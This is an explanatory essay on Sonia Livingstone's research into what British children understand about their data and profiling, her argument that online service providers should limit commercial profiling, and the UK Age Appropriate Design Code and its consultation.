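# Sonia Livingstone on children's data, privacy, profiling and the Age Appropriate Design Code

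## What children understand about their data and privacy

Sonia Livingstone is a social psychologist at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE) who studies how children live with digital media. In 2018 and 2019 she directed a project on what children in Britain know about the personal data that online services collect from them. She worked with Mariya Stoilova, a postdoctoral researcher at LSE, and Rishita Nandagiri, then a doctoral student there. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, paid for the research. Livingstone has since used the results to argue that the companies that run the services should be responsible for protecting children's data.

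In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. In May, the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), came into force. The same month, the UK Parliament passed the Data Protection Act, which told the Information Commissioner's Office to write an Age Appropriate Design Code for online services that children are likely to use. Regulators knew little about these children. Livingstone, Stoilova and Nandagiri write in *Children's data and privacy online* (2018) that the long consultations over the GDPR barely included children's views, although the law rests on assumptions about when children are mature enough to consent and whether they can follow terms and conditions.

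### Three contexts and three kinds of data

Datafication means turning everyday activity into data that someone can record, analyse and sell. A chat on an app, unlike one in a playground, leaves a record on a company's servers, along with the time, the device and often the place.

Profiling is the automated use of personal data to infer or predict things about a person, for instance to choose which adverts or videos to show them. Much of it works by comparing people. In *Talking to children about data and privacy online*, Livingstone, Stoilova and Nandagiri (2019) explained to children that companies gather data from many people, "match who you are like and then they can make predictions about you". A girl who has never told a service that she likes football may still get football videos because people with similar records watched them.

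Livingstone, Stoilova and Nandagiri (2018), in *Conceptualising privacy online*, started from the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum's definition of privacy as "a right to appropriate flow of personal information", rather than from the ideas of secrecy or control over who knows what that people often have in mind. By this definition, a patient can tell a doctor about an illness without losing privacy, but loses it if the doctor tells the patient's employer. The researchers liked the definition because it avoids the usual complaint that children are foolish, either for hiding things or for failing to hide them, and directs attention to what a child thinks is appropriate to share, and with whom.

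The researchers then divided privacy into three contexts, according to whom it involves. Interpersonal privacy is privacy from people one knows or meets. Institutional privacy concerns public bodies such as schools and health services, and commercial privacy concerns businesses. They also distinguished three types of data, adapted from the privacy lawyer Simone van der Hof. Data given is what a person contributes, usually knowingly, such as a post or a date of birth. Data traces are what a person leaves behind, mostly unknowingly, by using a service, such as location, cookie records and the identity of the device. Inferred data is what people, or more often algorithms, derive from the other two.

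Suppose a 13-year-old posts a photo of herself and two friends at a skate park, from an account she has set to private.

| Type of data | What it might include here | Who holds it | What the private setting controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data given | The photo, the caption, the friends' tags, the date of birth on her account | Her approved followers see the photo; the company holds all of it | Which other users can see the photo |
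| Data traces | Time of posting, phone model, IP address, perhaps location, how long she then spends on other posts | The company, and any advertising or analytics firms it shares them with | Nothing |
| Inferred data | That she likes skateboarding, lives nearby, is close to these two friends and is younger than the age she typed in | The company, which can use it to aim adverts and recommendations at her | Nothing |

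She has dealt sensibly with the interpersonal context, because strangers can't browse her pictures, though a follower could still take a screenshot. The setting makes no difference in the commercial context, because the company receives the photo either way. Switching off the app's access to her location would prevent some of the traces, but that is a separate setting, usually in the phone. The institutional context applies if she posts over the school's Wi-Fi and the school's filter logs her visit.

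The contexts also differ in which data matters most. Between friends, it is mainly data given. Schools and health services collect a lot of data but often do not fully analyse it. *Digital by Default* (Stoilova, Livingstone and Nandagiri, 2020) argues that the most valuable data for businesses is what they infer and build into profiles. The contexts can overlap, as when a homework app belongs to a company but holds school records.

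This grid is the team's answer to the "privacy paradox", the observation that young people say they care about privacy and then share personal information on public platforms. The paradox depends on treating privacy as one thing. The girl at the skate park cares who sees her photo and has acted on that concern. She hasn't acted on the company's use of the photo, but her only choices were to accept the company's terms or leave. The meaning of "public" also varies. In earlier fieldwork by Livingstone and Julian Sefton-Green, a 13-year-old Londoner called Facebook public and Twitter private. Her Facebook profile was locked, but everyone she knew was on Facebook, whereas hardly any of her friends used Twitter.

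The answer explains much of the paradox, though probably not all of it. In its review of earlier studies, the team notes that teenagers weigh risks against opportunities and tend to favour the immediate benefit. Some know roughly what they are giving up and want the app anyway, an ordinary trade-off that can be explained without a theory of contexts.

### What earlier research had covered

Before going into schools, the team mapped the existing evidence. They searched 19 databases for research published in English since 2007 and found 9,119 items, and their expert advisers suggested 279 more. They removed duplicates and irrelevant results, applied stricter criteria to the rest and ended with 105 empirical studies, which they coded by age group, type of privacy and type of data.

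Livingstone and colleagues found that research coverage was uneven. They counted 86 studies that dealt with interpersonal privacy, 37 with commercial privacy and 8 with institutional privacy (a study could fall under several headings). By data type, 93 dealt with data given, 27 with traces and 7 with inferred data. The team could therefore find only seven studies that touched on what profiling produces, just as the ICO was preparing to write rules for children's data. Only ten studies covered children aged four to seven, and two covered children under four. Few researchers had asked whether infringements of privacy harm children, as Livingstone, Stoilova and Nandagiri (2019) pointed out in *Children's understanding of personal data and privacy online*.

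The research that did exist mostly produced similar findings. Children aged five to seven understand secrets and hiding, but tend to think of tracking by a trusted adult as helpful. Teenagers manage their image and audience with some skill, but have a poor idea of where data goes. In a guide to this literature, Nandagiri, Livingstone and Stoilova describe work by Leanne Bowler and colleagues with 11- to 18-year-olds, most of whom imagined data as static and stored in a single place.

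### The focus groups and juries

The main fieldwork took place in six secondary schools, two in London and the other four in Scotland, Wales, Essex and the Midlands. The researchers ran 28 focus groups with 135 children, nearly all from three school years (ages 11–12, 13–14 and 15–16). They also held 15 interviews with parents and children together and talked to 16 teachers. In March 2019, they held three "child juries" with 18 children to judge teaching materials and vote on recommendations.

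Some numbers differ between the project's publications. *Children's data and privacy online* (Stoilova, Livingstone and Nandagiri, 2019) gives the number of children as 150, rounded from 151, with 135 in focus groups and 16 in interviews with their parents. The 2020 article's total of 169 also includes the 18 jurors. The 2019 findings report gives the average length of a focus group as 173 minutes, which is a misprint for 73, since the groups ran for 34 hours and 16 minutes altogether.

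In pilot sessions, the researchers asked children to list the data they had shared, and the children mentioned little besides names and photos. They did not think of what they did online as data. So the team introduced the subject gradually. Children first wrote the apps they had used that week on sticky notes, then went through a deck of words such as "cookies", "algorithms" and "encryption" and said which ones they knew.

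Next, the researchers ran a data-sharing exercise using cards that each named a type of data, such as location, internet searches, health or school records. There were 13 types at first and later nine. The children placed each card under one or more of four headings: share with online contacts; share with my school, GP or future employer; share with companies; keep to myself. The researchers then asked them to think again, considering what their friends and parents post about them and what their apps collect without their noticing. Children often chose "keep to myself" at first, then admitted that services ask for this information and that they feel obliged to provide it. At the end, a researcher mixed the cards into one pile, explained profiling, and gave out a worksheet on what information about them is held online and what is wrong in it.

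This is a good way to introduce a topic that children find abstract, but it also shapes their answers. Livingstone and colleagues acknowledge that they needed "much prompting", and their script includes lines like "So maybe the internet knows quite a lot about you!" The children's early comments about their apps and habits are decent evidence of what they believed before the research. Their indignation about profiling came partly from having just learned of it.

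### What the children thought

Children first learn about privacy from dealing with other people. Stoilova and colleagues found that they apply the same rules to schools and companies. The children talked about "the people" at Instagram, and a girl of 13 or 14 in Scotland guessed that whoever knew what she posted online was "probably some geek at Amazon". They were offended by the idea of a stranger keeping their private information, so they assumed a company would also see that it was wrong. They trusted schools even more. A boy of 11 or 12 said, "they're my school, they're going to keep my data safe".

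Not all of this trust was naive. One older boy reasoned that if companies mess up, "it's going to affect their reputation massively". That risk is real, but only for misconduct that customers find out about.

The children put most of their effort into managing data given. They untagged photos, switched Snapchat's map to "ghost mode" and blocked people. One girl of 11 or 12 kept a private account for herself and an open one where she posted only drawings. They understood data traces less well. Most had noticed that adverts follow searches, and one girl thought this might help her find cheaper beans. But most were surprised that services record things unconnected with any deliberate act, such as the type of browser or the time spent on a page. As for inferred data, few realised that methods similar to those behind the search-related adverts select much of the rest of what they see.

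Many children thought their data too dull for anyone to want. "I'm only one person out of all the hundreds and millions", said one boy in the Midlands. Others said they had nothing to hide. This reasoning would be sound if a person had to read each child's file, but profiling doesn't require that. An ordinary record is useful for profiling because it can be compared with millions of other ordinary records.

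Children also trusted tricks because they pictured a human snoop. They gave false names and ages, searched "incognito" or switched devices, and expected this to work on companies as it works on parents. "If you didn't use your name, they wouldn't know it was you", said a girl of 15 or 16. A boy in Essex picked "other" for his gender, reasoning that "if you put 'male', you're halving the probability they can find it's you". That reasoning would work for someone hiding in a crowd, but it helps little against a company that can recognise his phone.

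The vocabulary also confused children. They asked why agreeing counts as "consent" if they can't use the service otherwise, and why "deleted" accounts come back when they log in again. Many objected on principle to what companies do with their data. "It shouldn't be any of their business", said a boy of 13 or 14. Another found it "weird and wrong". A minority blamed themselves, including a girl who said that because she had accepted the terms and conditions, "it's my fault if they take my data".

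Children's understanding depended less on age than one might expect. The researchers met well-informed 11-year-olds and confused 16-year-olds, and found no "magic" age at which understanding arrives. Parents were more sceptical of companies than their children were, but they could be confused too. Talking about what corporations might do with the data, one London parent admitted "I don't know where I am on that myself". The team did not measure adults and children on the same questions, so it is unclear how much of the children's confusion was due to their age and how much to the difficulty of the subject.

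The researchers also asked children what companies should do differently. Children of all ages wanted deletion to be permanent, terms and conditions to be short and visual, and someone to respond when they complain. They wanted default settings that keep accounts private and location and cameras off, and they wanted companies to stop passing their data to other sites. The youngest group would let under-13s use social media with private accounts. The oldest asked companies to collect only relevant information, delete it after perhaps two years, explain what they hold and allow people to opt out. One entry from this group was just "leave me alone". More free content was another popular request, but it is hard to reconcile with the others because advertising pays for much of that content. At least some of those aged 13 and 14 had noticed this, since they suggested apps that cost money and respect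 privacy.

The sample and the date of the fieldwork limit how far these findings generalise. The researchers found the schools through personal contacts, the schools chose participants from volunteers, and most participants were white. None were under 11 or from Northern Ireland. Focus groups can show how children reason, but not what share of British children reason that way. The fieldwork also predates ChatGPT by more than three years, and the facilitators' list of popular apps still included Musical.ly, which has since become part of TikTok.

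### What research since 2024 adds

The closest thing to a follow-up to the LSE project is a study the ICO commissioned from the research agency Revealing Reality. Each year since 2024, the agency has reported on about 30 children across the UK, many of them the same from year to year. Its researchers interview and film the children at home. They also examine the apps the children use, so they can compare what a child believes with what the software does. This makes up for a weakness of the LSE project, which relied on what children said. The sample is still small, however, and the ICO paid for both studies.

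Revealing Reality's *How data shapes children's digital lives* reports that, in the first year of the research, children rarely thought about data when they joined a platform. The third round, conducted with children aged 8 to 17 from October 2025 to January 2026, repeats several of the LSE findings almost word for word. In Revealing Reality's *Children's Data Lives*, published in August 2026, an 11-year-old called Amy says of what the company behind her homework platform might do with her information, "I don't think they pay attention to every single student". Another 11-year-old believed that only her family and teachers could see her records on a school app. Children and parents assumed that a platform was fine if the school had chosen it.

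Children seem to understand personalisation better than they used to. Most of those on social media could now explain that their feed responds to what they like, share or watch to the end, which few of the LSE children had understood. Sean, 17, gets videos about cars, while his friend, a barber, gets videos about haircuts. This change may be due more to TikTok than to teaching, because a feed that shifts within minutes makes personalisation very easy to see. Children still know little about where their data goes. Those playing free mobile games were barely aware that some of these games send their precise location to firms around the world. Research Live's *ICO finds growing gap between parental confidence and reality of children online* reports that one boy had shared his precise location with 141 vendors and 71 advertising partners.

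The main new development is artificial intelligence, which only a few of the children were actively using in the second year and almost all were using by the third. Revealing Reality found that they knew what it could do but had little idea how it worked or what data it collected. A 12-year-old had left on the ChatGPT setting that lets OpenAI train its models on his conversations, and he thought it meant that the software learns from mistakes in general. A 13-year-old boy who was feeling low asked ChatGPT for advice about his mental health and gave his age and location, thinking more detail would get him better help. Afterwards he panicked, because he thought a real person might have read it and might take him away from his parents.

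That boy was applying interpersonal rules to a company, as the LSE children did in 2018, but the risks are now greater. Those children were careful about what they shared but lost track of what companies collected. With a chatbot, a child may knowingly type out the most sensitive material in what feels like a private conversation. Younger children may do this too. In an ICO survey of 1,000 parents of 4- to 11-year-olds, 22% said their child had shared personal information such as health details with AI tools, according to Nation.Cymru's *Treat online privacy like stranger danger, regulator warns parents*. The true figure could well be higher, because parents won't know about every such conversation.

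Children still commonly give false ages, but now mostly to get access to services. "I always put it a couple years older", one 15-year-old told Revealing Reality. In an ICO survey of more than 4,000 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents, 31% of the children said they had got around an age check. A service that believes a false age will treat the child as someone older, and the child loses any protection meant for younger users.

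MLex's *Over half of children would bypass age checks* (2026) reports that, in the same survey, children who talk about online privacy with their parents every week are more likely to feel that privacy settings keep them safe. The ICO presents this result as encouraging. Those children may choose better settings, but the survey measured only whether they felt protected, and the girl at the skate park would also have felt that way.

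## Why Livingstone holds providers responsible for limiting profiling

Livingstone argues across two pieces, the article *Children: a special case for privacy?* (2018) and the essay *It's None of Their Business!* (2019), that the companies that run online services, rather than the children who use them, should be responsible for limiting commercial profiling. In the essay, she criticised an August 2019 Facebook advertising campaign about its privacy controls, which pictured a settings menu with "only me" ticked. She objected that nobody wants privacy at the cost of social isolation, and that Facebook itself sees everything whichever box people tick.

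Livingstone argues that neither children themselves, their teachers, their parents, nor a law that sets an age of consent can adequately protect children from profiling. This is her main reason for holding providers responsible for limiting it.

### What a child can see and refuse

Children can only manage data they know about. In the focus groups, they put their effort into posts and photos, but companies also hold traces children rarely notice and inferences they never see. Adults tell children to choose who can see a post and to delete what they regret, but Livingstone points out that this advice deals with other people and does nothing about companies. She writes that when a child uses Instagram or WhatsApp, the child's data goes to dozens of Facebook's partners, because advertisers bid in instant auctions to reach users with particular profiles.

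The GDPR gives people rights to see, correct and erase data about themselves, but a child can use these rights only if she knows which companies to ask. Users have never heard of many of the firms that receive their data. Livingstone also thought it unclear how a child could seek redress in practice.

Livingstone argues that consent does not solve this problem. A company has to explain what it will do and the user can refuse, but refusing usually means losing the service. The terms may mention hundreds of data brokers and other third parties without offering a version of the service that doesn't involve them. When the GDPR took effect, the Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems challenged Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp on these grounds, calling the practice "forced consent".

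A teenager can't easily find out what data a social network takes in exchange for its service, and another network is little use to her if her friends stay on the first one. A defender of the companies could answer that most purchases are take-it-or-leave-it, and that nobody thinks a cinema forces its customers to pay. But those customers know the price in advance and can go to another cinema. The objection to consent is weaker for a puzzle game, which a child can delete without losing much, although she won't know what data it takes either.

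### Teachers and parents

Livingstone wants earlier and better digital education for children, but she argues that literacy depends on legibility, since even skilled readers can't read what is illegible. Companies keep their methods of inference and profiling opaque, and she asks how children can be responsible for something that "their parents, teachers or even policy experts" don't understand. In her view, even much greater transparency would be useless without real choices about what to share, with whom and for what purpose.

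An Australian experiment described in Livingstone, Stoilova and Nandagiri's 2018 evidence review supports her position. The education researchers Neil Selwyn and Luci Pangrazio gave teenagers aged 13 to 17 an app that demonstrated how companies gather personal data. The teenagers found the location tracking creepy and tried countermeasures such as ad blockers, false locations and altered selfies. Few changed their habits afterwards, because they doubted that anything would work and lacked the time and expertise to keep it up. In a more encouraging study from the same review, of 363 Belgians aged 16 to 18, those who worried more about privacy were more sceptical of targeted adverts and less inclined to buy. This is only a correlation, but education may weaken an advert's influence even if it can't prevent the profiling behind it.

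Parents are the other obvious candidates for this responsibility. Livingstone writes that the GDPR assumes "conscientious parents and dutiful children", while real families lack time, share devices and keep secrets from each other. *Growing up in the online world* (2026), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reports that some respondents to a UK government consultation also pointed out that parental consent doesn't limit profiling if the parent simply says yes.

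Parental control can also protect a child from companies while reducing her privacy at home. *Children's Rights and Online Age Assurance Systems* (Livingstone, Nair and colleagues, 2024) cites a European survey about requiring parental permission for under-16s to use social media, apps and smart devices. Most parents thought the requirement would help them stay in control. But between a fifth and two-fifths, depending on the country, thought it would harm children's privacy from their parents or limit children's ability to make decisions.

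Livingstone and colleagues expect that relying on parents will widen inequality, because parents differ in resources and expertise. This is plausible, though the evidence in the 2018 review is mixed. In an American study, teenagers with better-educated parents worried more about privacy and were more likely to restrict their profiles. But a European survey found that children from poorer homes were much less likely to have a public profile or to share an address or phone number. Both results concern data that children give out themselves, so neither shows which families' children companies profile most.

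### The "digital age of consent"

The law could instead set an age at which children may decide for themselves. Article 8 of the GDPR sets this age at 16 but lets each country lower it to as little as 13. Below that age, a company that relies on consent must get it from a parent and make reasonable efforts to check that the parent gave it. Livingstone reproduces a count by Ingrida Milkaite and Eva Lievens of Ghent University, which shows that by June 2018 countries had chosen ages across that whole range.

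| Age in June 2018 | Countries |
|---|---|
| 13 | Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Poland, Portugal, Spain, Sweden, UK |
| 14 | Austria, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Italy |
| 15 | Czech Republic, Greece, Slovenia |
| 15 or 16 | France |
| 16 | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Ireland, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, Romania, Slovakia |

Belgium's age limit is three years lower than the Netherlands'. Livingstone thinks this probably reflects differences in how countries weigh children's protection against their freedom to take part, rather than in how early children mature.

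Article 8 of the GDPR applies only where a company's legal basis for processing data is consent, but many people, including some child safety campaigners, took it to set a minimum age for all online services. Consent is one of six legal bases in the GDPR. Others include performing a contract and the company's "legitimate interests". Livingstone traces the mistake to two meanings of "consent". A user consents to a service by ticking "I agree", but the company may rely on a different legal basis for using the data.

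In 2018, Facebook seemed to rely on consent only for sensitive data and targeted advertising. A 14-year-old in Germany could therefore join without asking her parents, but Facebook would need their consent to target adverts at her, whereas in Denmark her own consent would be enough. WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, raised its minimum age in Europe to 16 and relied on users to be truthful about their age.

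People still make this mistake. The *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* allows British ministers to set the age anywhere from 13 to 16, with different ages for different services. In the government's consultation, 54% of respondents to the full questionnaire wanted 16 and 12% wanted to keep 13, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reports that some of them thought a higher age would restrict access to services. In July 2026, the government left the age at 13 for now. It first wants to see what its under-16 social media ban achieves, which it expects to bring into force in spring 2027.

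Livingstone's deeper objection is that children don't become competent at any particular age. She cites a survey in which Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, asked children and young people whether they could trust the websites that Google lists. The proportion who knew that only some are trustworthy rose with age among younger children but changed little in the early teens, so she saw no "magic switch" at 13 or 16. The 2018 review adds that a 15-year-old from a poor home might know about as much as an 11-year-old from a well-off one.

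Trusting search results is different from understanding profiling, though. A New Zealand study in the review came closer to measuring that understanding. It examined whether people knew that apps can take information they don't need and use it for purposes such as advertising. Only 1% of those aged 8 to 12 knew, compared with 15% of those aged 13 to 17 and 26% of those aged 18 to 21. Understanding grew with age, but about three-quarters of the young adults still lacked it.

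Livingstone's project Parenting for a Digital Future also asked a nationally representative sample of UK parents when their child would be, or had been, old enough to make their own decisions about websites and apps. The average answer was 13 and the most common was 16. The average was 10.6 among parents of two-year-olds and 15.6 among parents of 17-year-olds. Among parents of 13- to 17-year-olds, 79% said at least 14. Livingstone concludes that parents of teenagers consider the UK's age of 13 too young.

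Parents of older children may know better than parents of toddlers, who are guessing. But the age parents give rises so steadily with the age of their child that it may partly reflect reluctance to let go. The question also concerned independence in general, and a parent could trust a 13-year-old to choose her own apps without thinking that she understands what they do with her data.

A fixed legal age is still useful because it is easy to apply, even if it is somewhat arbitrary, like the driving age. But the evidence undermines the idea that a 13-year-old's agreement settles what a company may do with her data. The UK Parliament partly accepted this in 2018, when it chose 13 for Article 8 but also required the Code, which covers everyone under 18.

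### Whether profiling harms children

Livingstone needs a reason to think that profiling is wrong or harmful, because the fact that children, teachers and parents can't limit it doesn't show that anyone needs to. The evidence of harm is thin. In its own review, her team calls the evidence on the negative consequences of privacy breaches for children "rather scarce". The review describes a Dutch study which found that adverts matched to the hobbies of 9- to 13-year-olds made them like the brand more and increased their intention to buy. This shows that targeted adverts can influence children, but not that the influence harms them.

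The trials that the UK government reported in 2026 don't settle the matter either, because they changed how much teenagers used social media apps but not how the apps profiled them. About 300 teenagers took part, and some spent four weeks with a 15-minute daily limit on each app, an overnight curfew or no social media apps at all. They generally reported better sleep and concentration.

Livingstone and colleagues argue that, as a precaution, regulators may ban practices such as profiling children for commercial purposes even when evidence of harm is lacking. They compare this with pornography, which lawmakers kept from children because of the perceived risk, without conclusive clinical evidence.

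She also argues from children's rights, and this argument does not depend on measurable harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children a right to privacy and to protection from economic exploitation. If a stranger secretly reads a girl's diary, he wrongs her even if she never finds out and nothing comes of it. Similarly, a company can wrong a child by building a profile of her that she did not knowingly agree to. This is a good reason to make companies justify profiling rather than make children prove that it hurt them.

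But the Convention also gives children rights to information, expression and play, so regulators still have to decide how much of one right to give up for another, which depends partly on the size of the harm. The argument from rights is stronger against targeted advertising than against personalised feeds, because profiles that help advertisers do little for the child directly, while a boy who likes cars may be glad that his feed is full of them.

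In *The UK shouldn't rush to a social media ban for children under 16*, from January 2026, before the government announced its ban, Livingstone urged caution, asked for more evidence and wanted children to have a say. A critic could accuse her of demanding proof only for policies she dislikes. Her positions on profiling and the ban are compatible if limits on profiling mainly restrict companies, while a ban deprives children of something they value. That depends partly on whether the services can survive without profiling.

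### Age checks, adults and advertising

A company that has to treat children differently needs to know which users are children, and finding out can mean collecting more data about everyone. Livingstone warned in 2018 that this might undermine data minimisation, the principle that companies should collect no more than they need.

Livingstone's 2024 article with colleagues describes the drawbacks of several ways to check a user's age. An identity card reveals more than a person's age. Credit cards exclude most children and some adults. Facial scans work less well for some groups than for others. Some companies estimate age from how people behave online, which means profiling users, including those who should not be profiled. Asking for a date of birth collects little data, but it is unreliable because children lie.

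A better method is an age token, stored on a phone, which can confirm that someone is old enough without identifying them. Such tokens were not widely available in 2024. In June 2026 the EFF, an American digital rights group, said there was still no reliable way to check every internet user's age while preserving privacy. Livingstone and colleagues think that age assurance could respect children's rights but mostly doesn't yet. They also mention that providers can avoid the need to check ages by making a service suitable for all ages.

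Livingstone had suggested something similar in 2018, when she wrote that limiting the commercial exploitation of all users may work better than picking out children. This would also protect a child who has given a false age. She worried that special treatment for children makes everyone else look "invulnerable and invincible", although adults don't read terms and conditions either. Most of her premises also apply to adults, who can't see what companies infer about them and have no more power to negotiate than children have.

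The broader proposal is harder to defend politically, however, because many people who would protect a 12-year-old from a bad bargain think adults should be free to make one. Livingstone can answer that people can hardly choose a bargain freely if they can't find out its terms, but then her case no longer depends on anything special about childhood.

It would also cost companies more, and advertising pays for services that children value. In *Government confirms further online safety measures for young people*, Coogan Jobes (2026) says that IAB UK, the trade body for digital advertising, opposed a higher age of digital consent because it believed this could harm the ad-funded web without giving young people meaningful extra protection. Replacing adverts with subscriptions might exclude the poorest children. The Australian teenagers who found location tracking creepy also still accepted targeted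 adverts as part of using a phone.

This is a serious objection to banning adverts but a weaker one to limiting profiling, because a company can show trainer adverts beside football videos without knowing anything about the viewer, as television does. Such adverts may earn less, and some services might close or start charging. Coogan Jobes does not quantify the loss, so it is hard to say how much children would lose.

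### Data that schools pass to companies

A child can delete Instagram but can't refuse the software her teacher uses to set homework. The Digital Futures Commission, a research programme of the campaigning charity 5Rights Foundation, studied this problem with Livingstone. At the launch of its report on education data in June 2022, she said that children and parents have very little choice about what data schools collect (Smith, 2022, *Digital Futures Commission: Education Data Reality*). School staff told the researchers that the technology brought only modest benefits (extract in The Living Library, *Education data reality*).

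Hooper, Livingstone and Pothong (2022), in *Problems with data governance in UK schools*, examined Google Classroom and ClassDojo, which schools use widely. The Digital Futures Commission announced that both were failing to comply with data protection law and leaving pupils open to commercial exploitation. Livingstone told RNZ (2022), New Zealand's public broadcaster, that the team had "spent a year with lawyers" trying to understand what happens to the data, and that the companies made this "really impossible". This strongly supports her point about legibility, since schools can hardly teach children what happens to their data if lawyers could not establish it in a year.

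School technology also complicates her conclusion, because the school chooses the product and signs its pupils up. Providers may bear the duty to limit profiling, but a single school has little power over Google, and in the examples below it takes a government to make providers fulfil that duty. Livingstone told RNZ that the Dutch government, after a big investigation, required Google Classroom to meet a higher standard than in Britain. The Digital Futures Commission proposed procurement rules, binding guidance for the sector, and codes and standards. The UK has since committed itself to a code of practice for education technology, according to 5Rights' *New UK data law*.

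Generative AI has brought more companies into the classroom. Atabey, Sylwander and Livingstone (2025), in *A child rights audit of GenAI in EdTech*, examined five AI tools used in education by trying them out, reading their policies and consulting children, teachers and experts. MagicSchool AI, which offers tools for teachers and pupils, exposed children to commercial tracking by default, including by companies that advertise on adult websites. Microsoft Copilot activated advertising trackers, such as Google Ads, when a child used it. The writing assistant Grammarly handled children's data in ways that contradicted its privacy commitments. Mind's Eye, an art tool for disabled people, could help children express themselves but was unclear about how it shared data. With the fifth tool, the chatbot service Character.AI, the researchers also worried about harmful content and emotional dependency.

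AoIR's *A child rights audit of GenAI in EdTech*, an announcement of the audit, states that all five tools shared children's data in ways that break the GDPR. The researchers made that judgement, not a regulator, and 5Rights, which campaigns on these issues, funded the work. Five case studies can't show how common such tracking is, and a tracker shows that data left the classroom but not what anyone did with it. But the audit also found that many of the claimed educational benefits are unverified. This makes the tracking harder to justify than on a free social network, because schools could teach with the same tools without advertising trackers.

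## The Age Appropriate Design Code and what it changed in Britain

The Age Appropriate Design Code makes the companies that run online services responsible for children's data, as Livingstone wants. Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who chairs 5Rights, campaigned for it while Parliament debated the Data Protection Act 2018. Section 123 of the Act applies the Code to online services "likely to be accessed by children" and requires the Information Commissioner to take account of children's different needs at different ages and of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child.

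The ICO gathered evidence in the second half of 2018, published a draft in April 2019 and sent the government a final text that November. The *Explanatory memorandum to the Age Appropriate Design Code 2020* (2020), from DCMS, the department then in charge of digital policy, accompanied the Code to Parliament in June 2020. The Code came into force on 2 September 2020, and companies had a year to adapt.

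A service is "likely" to be accessed by children if it is more probable than not that people under 18 will use it. A general video app can therefore fall under the Code even if its owner did not intend it for children. The ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2022), the current edition of the Code, explains that Parliament chose this wording because foreign laws that covered only services designed for children had left a gap. Adults-only services should focus on keeping children out, and online counselling is exempt.

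Because the Code is not itself a law, the ICO can fine a company only for breaching the GDPR or the related rules on cookies and electronic marketing. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ICO and the courts must still take the Code into account, so a company that ignores it will find it harder to show that it uses children's data fairly.

### What the standards mean for a video app

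The Code has 15 standards and covers inferred data as well as data that companies collect directly. Five standards matter most for profiling. The last column of the table applies them to an imaginary video app that is funded by advertising and chooses each user's next clip based on what they have watched.

| Standard | What it requires | What this could mean for the app |
|---|---|---|
| Best interests of the child | Designers make children's best interests a primary consideration | Before adding a feature that keeps people watching, the company considers what it does to children as well as what it earns |
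| Default settings | Settings start at high privacy unless the company has a compelling reason | A new account is private until the child chooses otherwise |
| Data minimisation | The company collects only what it needs for the parts of the service a child is "actively and knowingly" using | The app doesn't copy a child's contacts when she only wants to watch videos |
| Profiling | Profiling starts switched off unless the company has a compelling reason, and the company protects children from its harmful effects | Adverts based on viewing history start switched off, and any personalised feed must not push clips that damage a child's health |
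| Nudge techniques | The company doesn't steer children towards giving unnecessary data or weakening their privacy | The button for refusing personalisation is as easy to find as the one for accepting it |

The app must also either establish users' ages with as much certainty as the risks call for or apply the standards to everyone. The second option is close to Livingstone's 2018 suggestion of limiting commercial exploitation for all users.

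The profiling standard is weaker than it looks. After consulting on the draft, the ICO made clear that a company need not offer a privacy setting for data it needs to provide its core service. A map app, for example, needs the user's location. But a short-video company could argue that a personalised feed is its core service, and if the ICO agreed, the feed would be on by default. Targeted advertising is easier to classify as an extra, but a child can still switch it on by giving valid consent. The Code therefore changes the default but still relies on consent, the mechanism Livingstone trusts least.

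### What Livingstone's team told the ICO

Livingstone, Stoilova and Nandagiri answered the ICO's 2018 call for evidence with summaries of 64 studies. The ICO had hoped for age groups backed by research. The three researchers replied that children do not fall neatly into such groups, though they attempted a rough map of how understanding develops with age. They added that the UK doesn't teach children about the data brokers and profiling companies behind an app. They recommended privacy by design, enforcement, evaluation and ways for children to get redress, along with media education and support for parents.

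In 2019, while the ICO was finishing the Code, Stoilova, Livingstone and Nandagiri added advice based on the focus groups. They wanted policy makers to distinguish interpersonal, institutional and commercial privacy, to require protection by default and to keep consulting children.

The final text matches much of their advice. The ICO acknowledges that a family's only real choice is often to avoid a service altogether, and concludes that providers should take responsibility. One standard requires prominent tools for reporting concerns and exercising data rights. The text differs from their advice by including an annex on "age and developmental stages" and because none of its 15 standards distinguishes between privacy from other people and privacy from companies.

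This agreement does not show that the team influenced the Code. Before the call for evidence opened, the government had already committed to a list of topics for the ICO to cover, including default settings, data minimisation, location and profiling. The Commissioner mentions LSE research once in the foreword, as showing similar public concern about children's privacy.

The record of exchange with the ICO is clearer on school technology. Many companies' contracts described the school as the "controller", which decides how and why to use pupils' data, and the company as a mere "processor" following instructions. In 2023 the ICO clarified that these roles depend on who actually makes those decisions, whatever the contract says. It also explained when the Code covers a product that reaches children through a school. Livingstone and her three co-authors, who had been writing to the ICO about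 these problems, welcomed this in *A step towards clarity* (Atabey, Hooper and colleagues, 2023). They remained worried about biometrics, AI and weak limits on what companies may do with data obtained in schools.

### Objections to the draft

The ICO received more than 450 responses to its 2019 draft. Most respondents supported the draft's aims, according to the ICO's *Consultation on Age appropriate design* (2020), but online services and their trade associations had many objections.

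One objection was that "likely to be accessed" could cover almost every website, because most have a few child visitors. Some respondents preferred "directed at children". The ICO answered that Parliament had set the scope and that it could not exempt whole sectors, such as broadcasters or publishers. But it added the "more probable than not" test, which excludes sites that a child might visit but probably won't.

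Respondents also feared that companies would shut children out altogether or check everyone's age, which would mean collecting more personal data that hackers could steal. The ICO replied that the Code doesn't require age verification, since a company can protect all its users instead. It saw no conflict between age checks and data minimisation as long as companies collect only what they need to establish age and don't use it for anything else. That is a reasonable reading of the law, but it depends on companies keeping to those limits. Protecting everyone is also less attractive to a company that earns money from profiling adults.

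The third complaint was cost. Companies said they would lose advertising revenue, that they might have to charge for free products and that some services would leave Britain. The ICO pointed out that behavioural advertising, which targets people according to their online activity, already required consent. It also lengthened the transition from three months to twelve and promised to consider a company's size and resources. The ICO at first reported that the government saw no need for an economic impact assessment because the Code only explained existing law, but by June 2020 the minister had asked for one.

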